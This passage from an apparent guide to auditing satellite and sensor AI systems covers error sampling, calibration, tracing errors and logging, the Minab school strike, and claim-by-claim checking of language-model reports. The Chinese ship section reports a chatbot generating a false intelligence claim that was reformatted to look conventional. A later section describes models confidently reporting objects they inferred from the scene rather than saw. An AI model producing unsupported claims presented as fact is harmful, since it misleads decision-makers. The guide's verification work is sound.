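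Zaytar and colleagues also applied the method to Kenyan crop labels that people had collected along roads with helmet-mounted cameras. The estimated score fell from 0.93 to 0.61. Nobody can check the lower figure, because nobody has labels for the whole region, and it depends on a few heavily weighted labels. A low effective sample size is a warning sign of this dependence. It is calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 95 labels have a weight of 1 and five have a weight of 20, the 100 labels are equivalent to only about 18 equally weighted ones. In the European simulations, collecting labels near roads made almost no difference, so a roadside sample may be fine in one region and badly misleading in another.

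Newer versions of PPI bring smaller gains. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) reports intervals 9 per cent narrower than those of an earlier variant when estimating Amazon deforestation from 800 labels. Most auditors would benefit more from putting the effort into a proper random sample.

### Neighbouring tiles and consecutive frames

The margins above treat each check as separate evidence, but neighbouring tiles tend to be right or wrong together. One muddy riverbank can cause ten false alerts. When checks come in clusters of equal size, a common approximation for the number of independent checks they are worth is:

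effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of checks, m is the number in each cluster, and r measures how alike the results within a cluster are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). If the 300 alerts came from 30 riverbanks with ten alerts each, and r were 0.5, they would give about as much information as 55 independent checks. The margin of error on precision would grow from 4 percentage points to nearly 10. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European finding that a whole 10-by-10-kilometre block gave no more information about land cover than 25 random points.

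Clusters can still be worthwhile, but Olofsson and colleagues recommend them only where the savings or practical advantages are substantial. For example, a drone that has flown to a remote tile can photograph the 20 around it at little extra cost. The auditor then has to calculate the margin of error from the variation between clusters. One way is to draw whole clusters from the sample at random, with replacement, thousands of times, recalculate the error rate each time, and take the range containing the middle 95 per cent of results.

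Consecutive video frames are very similar. A camera recording 25 frames a second produces 1,500 a minute, so a truck parked in view for a minute could add 1,500 correct detections, and a reflection lasting as long could add 1,500 false ones. The auditor should count each truck or reflection as one event and sample events from different days and cameras. Monthly checks of the same forest tiles have a similar problem, because a pit hidden under trees in May is probably still hidden in June.

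### Results for each subgroup

An overall error rate can mislead if errors are concentrated in a few places. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global maps of surface water, all with an overall accuracy of 98 to 100 per cent. Accuracy fell to between 74 and 89 per cent along shorelines and riverbanks and in other error-prone areas. Someone who wants to know whether a river has moved needs the lower figures. The guidelines advise people who use a global map in one country to assess its accuracy there separately.

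Each subgroup needs a large enough sample of its own. If the agency divides its 300 checked alerts equally among six districts, each has 50. If eight of those 50 are correct, the district's estimated precision is 16 per cent, with an interval of about 8 to 29 per cent. Finding six of the ten interior pits gives an even wider interval for sensitivity, about 31 to 83 per cent. Tyukavina and colleagues consider 50 checks per group a reasonable minimum, and suggest 75 to 150 if the main aim is to estimate precision.

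Examining many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor calculates 20 independent 95 per cent intervals, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one misses the true rate. The auditor should therefore list the important subgroups before seeing the results, including any for which the agency has set a separate limit. If another subgroup looks unusually bad, the team can collect a new sample from it before drawing a conclusion.

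### Checking the confidence scores

Pustogvar and Thompson (2025) point out in *Pixel-level validation of land cover maps* that error rates for a whole map don't show which tiles are wrong. The system's scores vary by tile, but an auditor has to check what they mean. The agency can do this by sorting the 300 alerts it has already checked into score ranges and comparing the average score in each range with the share of alerts that contained a pit.

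| Score | Average score | Alerts checked | Pits found | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.69 | 0.60 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 2–8% |
| 0.70–0.89 | 0.80 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 9–23% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 0.95 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 37–63% |

Pits are more common at higher scores, so the scores rank the alerts sensibly, but they are far too high as probabilities. If a score of 0.95 were accurate as a probability, one alert in 20 would be false, but half of those alerts are false. The agency can replace the scores with the observed shares of pits and then test those shares on a new sample. Under its earlier cost rule, a drone flight is worthwhile when the chance of a pit is at least 2 per cent, so even the lowest-scoring group probably justifies a flight.

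This table covers only the tiles that raised alerts. To find out whether to lower the threshold, the agency would also have to check tiles that scored just below 0.50 and raised no alert. It would need a new table for a forest where pits are rarer, because a given score there would usually mean a lower chance of a pit. Good calibration is not enough to make a system useful. A program that gave every tile a score of 0.002 would be perfectly calibrated in this forest, but it couldn't help anyone decide where to look.

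For measurements, the equivalent check is whether the system's ranges contain the true value as often as they should. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) tested a model that predicts the number of fungal species in the soil. Its nominal 90 per cent ranges contained the observed number 85.4 per cent of the time. The share stayed between about 84 and 87 per cent whether the model predicted few species or many, so the ranges were slightly too narrow throughout.

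Good results on test data may not carry over to a whole map. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) used satellite images to map household wealth and adjusted its uncertainty ranges using older survey locations. That adjustment relies on new places resembling the surveyed ones, and the authors don't expect this to hold for their 2021 continental map. They therefore call the mapped ranges descriptive and don't claim that 90 per cent of them contain the true value. Before anyone uses such ranges to make a decision about a particular district, an auditor would want measurements from a random sample of places there.

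## Tracing errors through the processing stages

The agency can use sampling to estimate how often the system misses a pit, but not to find out what to repair. A cloud, a badly placed image, a weak model or an old database entry could each cause a miss, and each needs a different repair. To find the cause, the auditor starts from a wrong output and works back to the stage where the error entered.

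### Following one miss back

Suppose a drone finds a pit in a tile where the system raised no alert. The auditor first confirms that the pit was already there when the satellite passed, then collects what each stage produced for that tile: the raw image, the calibrated image, the image after positioning, the tile cut from it, the model's score, and the list of alerts left after other software removed duplicates and licensed mines.

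Next, the auditor runs the raw image through the chain again with the same software versions and settings, which should give the original result. If the model scored the tile at 0.31 in May and scores it at 0.58 now, something has changed that isn't recorded in the log, and the auditor has to identify it before going further.

The next step is substitution, in which the auditor replaces one stage's result with a correct one, reruns the later stages unchanged, and checks whether the alert appears. The positioning software had placed the image 60 metres too far east, so the edge of the tile cut the pit in half, and the model's score was 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50. When the auditor corrects the image's position, the score rises to 0.83 and the system raises an alert. Correcting the brightness instead gives 0.33 and no alert. The error therefore entered during positioning, although it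 first showed up in the model's score.

In a long chain, the auditor can start in the middle. If the pit is clearly visible in the image halfway along, it was lost at a later stage, and the auditor can ignore the earlier stages. Each check halves the number of stages that could be at fault, so three checks are enough for eight stages. For a false alert, the auditor searches the same way for the first stage at which the false pit appears.

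Substitution shows that a correction would have been enough, but other corrections might also have worked. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would also have caught this pit, but it would have produced many more false alerts. If haze and a bad position each keep the score below 0.50, the alert appears only after the auditor corrects both. If a trained interpreter can't see the pit in the raw image, perhaps because of cloud, the auditor records that the pit was lost at capture and moves on.

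### What the system has to log

The auditor can do this only if the system kept the right records at the time.

| Record | What to keep | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The original file, or a lasting link to it | Replay the chain from the start |
| Timestamps | Times of capture, processing and delivery, all on one clock | Compare the output with what was there at that moment |
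| Calibration | The figures used and the processing version | Tell a change on the ground from a change in the readings |
| Model | Version and settings | Reproduce the score |
| Scores and threshold | The score of every tile, including those without an alert | Tell a near miss from a complete failure |
| Database entries | A copy of each entry as the system read it, with the date someone last checked it | Find errors that came from old records |
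| Human edits | Who changed what, when and why, with the earlier value | Tell human errors from machine errors |

Every record also needs the same tile or object number, or the auditor will spend days working out which score belongs to which image.

At eight bytes each, 100,000 scores take up less than a megabyte a month, but the raw images, at 10 megabytes a tile, would add a terabyte. If the agency saves space by keeping only the images that led to alerts, it can trace false alerts but not misses. People may take months to discover a missed pit, so keeping every raw image for a year would be a reasonable minimum. Linking to a public archive would take less space, but the link may later lead to a different file if the archive reprocesses its images, as USGS did with the Landsat 5 heat band.

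Database entries are easy to lose because a correction often overwrites the old value. Suppose the system hid an alert because an outdated licence list showed a legal mine at that location. If a clerk has since corrected the list, the auditor will find an accurate list and a wrong output, and may blame the model.

The team can test the log quickly by picking 20 old outputs at random and trying to reproduce them. If the team can reproduce only 15, the agency should repair the log before it has to trace a serious error.

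### How losses accumulate

Small losses at each stage add up to a large one. If each of five stages keeps 95 per cent of the real pits that reach it, the whole chain keeps about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The system would report about 155 of the forest's 200 pits and fail the agency's minimum of 80 per cent, even though every stage looks good on its own. For the system to find 90 per cent of the pits, each stage would have to keep about 97.9 per cent of those that reach it.

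Multiplying the rates is correct if each rate counts only the pits that reached that stage. But suppliers often test each stage separately on a full set of pits. Multiplying those rates is correct only if failures at different stages are independent, and often they aren't. For example, a small pit in the shade is hard to see, easy to blur and hard for the model to recognise. If each of the five stages would lose 5 per cent of the full set, the chain keeps 95 per cent when they would all lose the same pits and 75 per cent when each would lose different ones. Independent failures would leave 77 per cent, which is close to the worst case.

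Shared failures are much more harmful when one sensor is supposed to back up another. Suppose the agency adds a second satellite, and each satellite would miss 10 per cent of the pits. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of the pits, or two out of 200, would be missed by both. If both fail under the same clouds and trees, they could miss the same 20 pits, and the second satellite would add nothing. Before counting on a backup, the auditor should check how many of the first sensor's known misses the second one found.

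The combined size of measurement errors depends on whether they are related. If an image is typically 12 metres out of place and the model typically misplaces a pit within the image by 9 metres, the combined error is √(12² + 9²), or 15 metres, as long as the two errors are unrelated. If they are always in the same direction, they add up to 21 metres. An auditor who knows only the size of each error should report both totals.

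### Which repair would help most

After tracing many misses, the auditor can count how many began at each stage. The table shows invented results for 100 missed pits, about five months' worth at 20 misses a month. The third column shows how many pits the system would have reported if the auditor had corrected that stage alone. The fourth gives an estimate of how many a real repair would recover.

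| Stage | Misses that began here | Put right by correcting this stage alone | Recovered by a real repair | Repair cost per year | Damage avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 40 | 10 | 8 | €300,000 | €192,000 |
| Positioning | 15 | 13 | 12 | €20,000 | €288,000 |
| Resizing the image | 10 | 4 | 4 | €10,000 | €96,000 |
| Model | 25 | 20 | 8 | €80,000 | €192,000 |
| Licence list | 10 | 10 | 9 | €5,000 | €216,000 |

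Capture causes the most misses, but fixing it with a subscription to a second satellite would lose money, because 30 of the 40 pits are so small that the resizing software or the model would lose them even in a clear image. Better positioning would prevent the most damage. Updating the licence list costs almost nothing and recovers more pits than either the second satellite or a retrained model.

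The model looks more promising in the third column than in the fourth because substitution hands the next stage the right answer every time, and no retrained model will do that. Of the 25 pits that the model missed, another five lie in areas that the old licence list wrongly shows as legal mines, so even the right answer wouldn't have led to an alert.

Correcting one stage at a time fixes 57 of the 100 misses, and the other 43 need corrections to at least two stages. For example, a clear image at full resolution might recover 30 of the 50 pits lost during capture and resizing, compared with 14 when the auditor corrects each stage separately. Testing a few likely pairs before choosing a repair is therefore worthwhile.

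The counts are also uncertain. Ten misses out of 100 have a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 17, so the auditor can't reliably tell whether the licence list or positioning causes more of them. A repair can make the results worse at first. For example, a model that learned from images that were slightly too bright may do badly when someone corrects the brightness. The agency should rerun the whole chain after each repair, including on pits that the system used to find.

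### Typical signs of a fault

Certain faults leave patterns across many outputs, which can tell the auditor where to begin.

| Fault | What the auditor sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Readings creep up or down over months, everywhere at once | Plot readings from ground that stays the same, such as bare desert |
| Misregistration | Outputs lie off the real objects by a similar distance and direction, and false changes appear along roads and riverbanks | Compare the image with landmarks whose positions are known |
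| Lost resolution | The system finds large objects but misses small ones that a person can see in the raw image | Calculate sensitivity by size |
| Clock error | Moving objects don't line up between two sources, and fast ones are further apart | Find an event that both sources recorded |
| Duplicate tracks | Counts jump where images overlap or after a signal drops out | Look for tracks that run side by side, or one that starts where another stops |
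| Stale records | The object and its position are right, but its name, owner or purpose is wrong | Sort the errors by when someone last checked the entry |

A clock error can look like misregistration. If two clocks differ by a minute, a ship travelling at 10 knots appears in two places about 300 metres apart. Anchored ships still line up, though, which they wouldn't if the image were in the wrong place.

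Stale records are the hardest of these faults to notice, because everything else in the chain may be working. The image can be sharp, the position accurate and the model correct in recognising a building, but a high score for "building" is no evidence about who uses it now.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school" (2026), the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

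The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images that show the school inside the compound in 2013 and behind its own fence, with a separate entrance, by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Military Times notes that the school also had its own website.

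The US government has said little on the record. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, would investigate the strike, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings by mid-October, and unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said officials meant to wait until at least after the November elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release the report.

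Public knowledge of the investigation therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who say investigators learned that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

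The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. That would date the images to about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the painted walls were already there. If so, the age of the images alone can't explain the mistake, because they should already have shown that the building was no longer part of the base. Newer images might still have prompted someone to look again.

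Officials who took part in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had found an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. Staff entered the site, still listed as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed it. Central Command had cut its own team from ten people to one, and the officials said that planners had also chosen not to involve these teams. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

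Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports a more serious allegation. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of them said commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. If it is true, a different fix is needed, because linking the analyst's tool to the database would only have added another warning for people who were already ignoring them.

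Several news organisations reported in March that the military had used outdated intelligence. Reuters (2026) cited two unnamed sources, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post article that cited a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. These reports may share sources, so they are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent reports would be.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that US forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It called the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence, because those who directed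 the strike knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian building. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at. This rules out the last stage as the source of the error, because the weapons worked as intended but were aimed at the wrong target. The US State Department rejected the report.

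According to Cohen, the military skipped a standard step for tracing the error. Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three phases. They completed the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered this review as of early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this phase and that the two could not run at once, though one of Cohen's sources said they could have. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with those involved, so commanders who were still ordering strikes may not have learned what went wrong.

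### Whether AI played a part

Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said it had not, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. In their view, human analysts had overlooked changes in the images and public information about the school.

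In September, the officials from the investigation gave a different account, saying that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The Los Angeles Times also cites two people familiar with Palantir's contracts, who said that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but that staff often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

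These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources were mostly explaining how the school got onto the list, while the investigators were describing why nobody took it off. No public evidence suggests that an AI model mistook the school for a naval building. But software can contribute to this kind of error without producing a wrong output, if people check less because they think the software is checking for them. The September account is better evidence on this point because the officials had seen the investigation, whereas Albergotti's article appeared within three weeks of the strike.

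Maven may also have had a more direct influence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets. If Maven moved the site up the list, it contributed to missiles hitting the school on the first day, before anyone had time for another look. The public can't tell whether it did. Finding out would require logs showing what the site's database entry contained when Maven read it, how Maven ranked the site, what warnings appeared on the screen and how long each reviewer spent on the site.

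Substitution works here as a thought experiment. According to the military experts in Albergotti's article, the site would have come off the list if someone had corrected the database entry to "school". That correction would probably have been enough whatever Maven did. A flawless system doing the same job as Maven would have changed nothing, because it would have processed the same wrong entry. A system built to check entries against recent images and public maps might have caught the error. Palantir has since added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says the functions have caught some anomalies.

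Outdated records have caused such errors without any AI. In 1999, the CIA used old maps and gave the military wrong targeting data. The resulting airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people (Straight Arrow News, *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*).

### Getting doubts into the record

MIDB, the target database behind the Minab strike, dates from the 1980s, and its replacement is years late. MIDB often depends on people typing in changes, which is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the military needed more than a year to update its most important targets there. The Los Angeles Times reports that at least two systems in which analysts record remarks about images have historically had no connection to MIDB.

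A link between systems would help only if somebody had to act on what came through it. In July, US senator Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and how the military then reviews that target. Officials can also consider disagreements about a target and any new images in an optional step called target vetting. It remains unclear whether Central Command vetted the targets of these strikes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

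The forest agency has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A ranger may notice that a licensed mine has closed and record this in a patrol diary that the alert software does not read. If illegal miners then move in, the software will keep hiding the alerts. The auditor can test for this by tracing forwards. With the agency's permission, they enter a remark labelled as a test where rangers normally write theirs, then check whether it reaches the person who maintains the licence list and whether that person has to respond.

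Records also need an expiry date. Suppose the list has 500 sites and 3 per cent of them change each year. After seven years without a check, about 96 entries will be wrong, compared with about 30 after two years. Once a site's entry is more than two years old, the agency could have the software stop hiding alerts there until a named person has rechecked the entry. If a manager overrides this rule to save time, the log should record the manager's name, the reason and the age of the entry.

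## Checking reports that language models write from sensor data

Suppose the forest agency adds a vision-language model, a language model that takes in images as well as text, to the end of its processing chain. Until now, an alert has consisted of a tile number and a score. The model reads the satellite image, the licence list, the patrol diaries and the river sensor data, then writes a short report for a manager.

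When a language model writes the report, the auditor may no longer have a usable confidence score. The model writes a sentence piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to come next. Some suppliers let users see these probabilities, but they reflect wording as well as facts. If the model would write "excavator" half the time and "digger" nearly all the rest, neither word has a high probability, although the model almost always reports the same machine. Users can ask the model how sure it is, but the number it gives is also generated text. The auditor has to compare that number with known cases before using it, as with the pit detector's scores.

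A report also contains many claims. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, a report with eight claims has about a 66 per cent chance of being entirely right, and a report with 20 claims has about a 36 per cent chance. The auditor should therefore ask whether a supplier's accuracy figure is for individual claims or whole reports.

Uncertainty is harder to see in prose than in a numerical score. A detector might score a hazy tile at 0.52, but a language model may write the same confident sentence about a hazy image as about a clear one. Readers may not compensate by checking more carefully. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that people using language models spend less and less time examining the results, a form of automation bias.

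A second run may also give a different report. Most language models choose partly at random among the likely next words, so a model could report two excavators in an image on one run and three on the next. Because rerunning the analysis may not reproduce a report, the log has to keep the report's exact text, the instructions and every document the model retrieved. An easy test is to run the model ten times on the same data. A claim that appears in only four of the ten reports needs other evidence before anyone relies on it. Even a claim that appears in all ten can be wrong, because the model may misread the same shadow every time.

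### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating through the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from an AI chatbot and was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the case public on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

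*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intelligence from intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

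Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source said the AI-generated report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

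All of this rests on unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many other outlets that carried the story were retelling CNN's article. The public doesn't know the ship's name, the exact date, the destination or the real cargo. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though that may matter little. A former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) says there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash with China.

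The published details don't establish how the chatbot went wrong, which is the most important gap for an auditor. Perfil calls the error a hallucination, meaning plausible but false information produced by a model, but other explanations fit just as well. The chatbot may have misjudged a real machine part that has both civilian and military uses, or it may have connected the manifest to an intercepted message about a different ship. Anyone with the manifest could quickly spot an invented item, but it would take a specialist to recognise that a real part was harmless. A human analyst working from the same records might also have made the same mistake.

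The analyst's second use of AI did a different kind of harm from the first because it hid that the finding was a chatbot's answer. A label like NGA's "machine-generated" mark might have led someone to check earlier, though such a label doesn't require anyone to check. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, US officials told CNN that no single set of rules covers how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One of CNN's sources said the error was not an isolated case.

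### Checking a report claim by claim

The officials who stopped the boarding traced the one claim the operation depended on to its source. An auditor can do the same for any report before anyone prepares to act on it.

The auditor first splits the report into single claims and links each one to the image, signal or record behind it. The auditor then marks each claim "observed" if a person can see it in the sensor data or read it in a record, "inferred" if it also needs an assumption, or "unsupported" if nothing in the data backs it. Next, the auditor checks the claims that matter to the decision against the original source. Finally, someone rewrites the report so that readers can see how certain each claim is.

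Suppose the forest agency's model writes these five sentences on 10 May:

> A mining pit of about 0.8 hectares has opened beside the river. Two excavators are working on its northern edge. Digging began between 3 and 9 May. The site has no licence and is run by the group behind the March pits upstream. Runoff from the pit has polluted the village's drinking water.

They contain eight claims.

| Claim | What it rests on | Mark | What the check found |
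|---|---|---|---|
| There is a pit beside the river | Image of 9 May | Observed | An interpreter can see it |
| It covers 0.8 hectares | About 890 pixels, each 3 metres square | Observed | 0.7 to 0.9 hectares |
| Two excavators are there | Two bright spots, each about three pixels long | Inferred | They could be trucks or sheds |
| They are at work | One still image | Unsupported | The image can't show this |
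| Digging began between 3 and 9 May | Images from both dates | Inferred | Cloud hid the site on 3 May, and the last clear image is from 21 April |
| The site has no licence | No entry in the agency's copy of the licence list | Inferred | The registry confirmed it by phone |
| The group behind the March pits runs it | A patrol diary about the March pits | Unsupported | The diary doesn't mention this site |
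| Runoff has polluted the drinking water | A river sensor that shows cloudier water since 5 May | Unsupported | Nobody has tested the drinking water |

The range for the pit's size allows an outline that is one pixel too wide or too narrow all the way round. The wrong date is the easiest mistake to overlook, because both images exist and a link to them would look convincing. The auditor has to open the image of 3 May to see the cloud. It isn't enough for the model to supply references, because it can cite a real document that doesn't support the sentence.

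The corrected report might read:

> An image from 9 May shows a mining pit of 0.7 to 0.9 hectares beside the river. Two objects on its northern edge may be vehicles or sheds. The pit was not there on 21 April. According to the registry, the site has no licence. River water downstream has been cloudier since 5 May, but nobody has tested the village's drinking water.

The agency's plans determine which claims it needs to check. The first claim alone is enough reason to send a drone, which will check it. A prosecutor needs to know who runs the site, and the start date could also matter if a licence expired on 30 April. The claim about drinking water is unsupported but may be true. Since people could be drinking polluted water, the agency should test the water at once and not simply delete the sentence.

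Each claim in a report should have its own statement of uncertainty. One overall figure, such as "70 per cent confidence", would hide that the pit is certain but the operator is unknown. An opinion piece summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* gives a similar example from 2011, when President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. The author imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent, which would look precise but hide what they disagreed about.

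Checking eight claims for each of the month's 1,178 alerts would take about 785 hours at five minutes a claim. Checking only the two most consequential claims in each report would take about 196 hours. The agency could also check every claim in a random sample of 50 reports to find out which kinds of claim tend to be wrong. If the model usually gets dates right but operators' names wrong, the agency can stop it from naming operators. As with neighbouring tiles, the 400 claims in that sample provide less information than 400 independent claims would.

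The method does not reveal what a report leaves out, either. If the report omits a second, smaller pit 200 metres away, all eight claims could be correct and the manager would still be misled. Someone also has to look at a sample of images before reading the reports, and list what a good report would have mentioned.

### Small objects in large images

The claim that there are two excavators is the kind that vision-language models often get wrong. *UHR-Micro* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on very small objects in very large satellite and aerial images. An average image measures 4,800 by 3,200 pixels and the object only about 50 by 30, or 0.01 per cent of the area. To answer the 11,072 questions about 1,212 images, models must find, identify, outline or count objects, or say how they are arranged.

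A preliminary study compared two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, first on whole images and then on 640-pixel-wide crops around the correct answer. Here are some of the scores, in per cent.

| Task | Qwen, whole image | Qwen, cut-out | InternVL, whole image | InternVL, cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find objects by searching the whole image | 2.1 | – | 2.3 | – |
| Find one object from a simple description | 16.3 | 48.2 | 6.7 | 38.4 |
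| Find one object among similar ones | 5.6 | 41.2 | 2.5 | 34.9 |
| Name the kind of object | 76.5 | 87.8 | 59.2 | 85.7 |
| Name the exact type, such as a ship model | 29 | 35 | 26 | 46 |
| Count the objects in one area | 12.9 | 32.5 | 30.4 | 52.7 |
| Say in which direction one object lies from another | 75 | – | 39 | – |

Answers take different forms, such as boxes, numbers and fixed choices, so scores are more comparable across a row than down a column. Even so, Qwen answered three-quarters of the questions about direction correctly but almost completely failed to find objects for itself. A demonstration in which a person points at an object and asks about it could therefore make the model look much better than it would be at searching a forest.

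Both models did much better with the cut-outs, so part of the problem is finding the object. Ni and colleagues call this a "resolution illusion", because a sharper image contains more detail but the model may not use it. Models can process only a limited amount of image data, so software often shrinks or compresses a large image first. If it reduces the average image to 1,024 pixels across, an object of 50 by 30 pixels becomes about 11 by 6. Shrinking the images this way lowered Qwen's average over all 16 tasks from 27.7 to 21.5 per cent but hardly affected InternVL's. An auditor should ask what size of image the model receives after any shrinking or compression.

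Cutting the whole image into pieces and searching them all raised Qwen's score for finding objects from 2.1 to 7.9 per cent, but it didn't improve the model's average score and took far more computing. The cut-outs in the table worked better because the researchers already knew where the object was, which an agency looking for unknown pits wouldn't know.

Ni and colleagues describe three failures. A model may miss the object, put it in the wrong place, or answer from the general scene without using the object. The third is particularly hard to notice because excavators are often near pits, so the guess will often be right. The auditor can test for it by painting over the two bright spots with the colour of the surrounding soil and running the model again. If the new report still mentions two excavators, the model didn't get them from the spots.

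These scores don't predict how every system will perform. Both models are small, with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest commercial models may do considerably better, although Ni and colleagues found only partial gains from larger models. The scores could also be too high, because the images come from existing public datasets that some models may have seen in training.

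If a supplier quotes a score from a test other than UHR-Micro, the size of the objects in that test matters. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, objects in VRSBench and CHOICE cover about 5 per cent of the image on average, roughly 500 times the share in UHR-Micro. A high score on either would be little evidence that a model can recognise a vehicle three pixels long. Even UHR-Micro may be too easy for some military work, since Whitworth said objects of interest take up 0.00002 per cent of the field of view, a share 500 times smaller than in UHR-Micro.

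### Using a second model as a checker

Checking hundreds of reports by hand is slow, but a second AI model can work well for narrow comparisons between a report and its sources. It can look for the date of an image, check whether a name appears in the patrol diary, or list sentences with no source. If the licence list is a simple table, ordinary software can check it more reliably than either model.

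For claims about an image, the checker should receive the claim and a full-resolution cut-out of the relevant part of the image, without the rest of the report. InternVL named the kind of object correctly 59 per cent of the time in whole images and 86 per cent of the time in cut-outs. This suggests that a checker looking closely at the reported position could correct some mistakes that the first model made with the whole image. It would still misname about one object in seven, and it couldn't find anything the report had left out, because it would see only the positions the report mentions.

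The same model can also re-examine the image. Ni and colleagues built a method called MAP, which collects close-up pieces of the image, records where each came from and fetches more if the evidence is insufficient. Across two models, it raised scores by an average of 8.65 percentage points. Ni and colleagues also designed the test, so an independent trial would be useful.

Asking another model the same question is less promising. On naming an object's exact type, Qwen scored 29 per cent and InternVL 26, so both must have been wrong on at least 45 per cent of the questions, even if they never got the same one right. An auditor comparing their answers would notice a problem where the wrong answers differed, but would take matching wrong answers as confirmation.

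A weak checker can also reject correct answers. On direction, Qwen scored 75 per cent and InternVL 39 per cent, so InternVL must have been wrong on at least 36 of every 75 questions that Qwen got right. If the agency threw out every answer on which the two disagreed, it would lose at least 48 per cent of Qwen's correct answers. Disagreement is a good reason to have a person check a claim, but it doesn't show which model is right.

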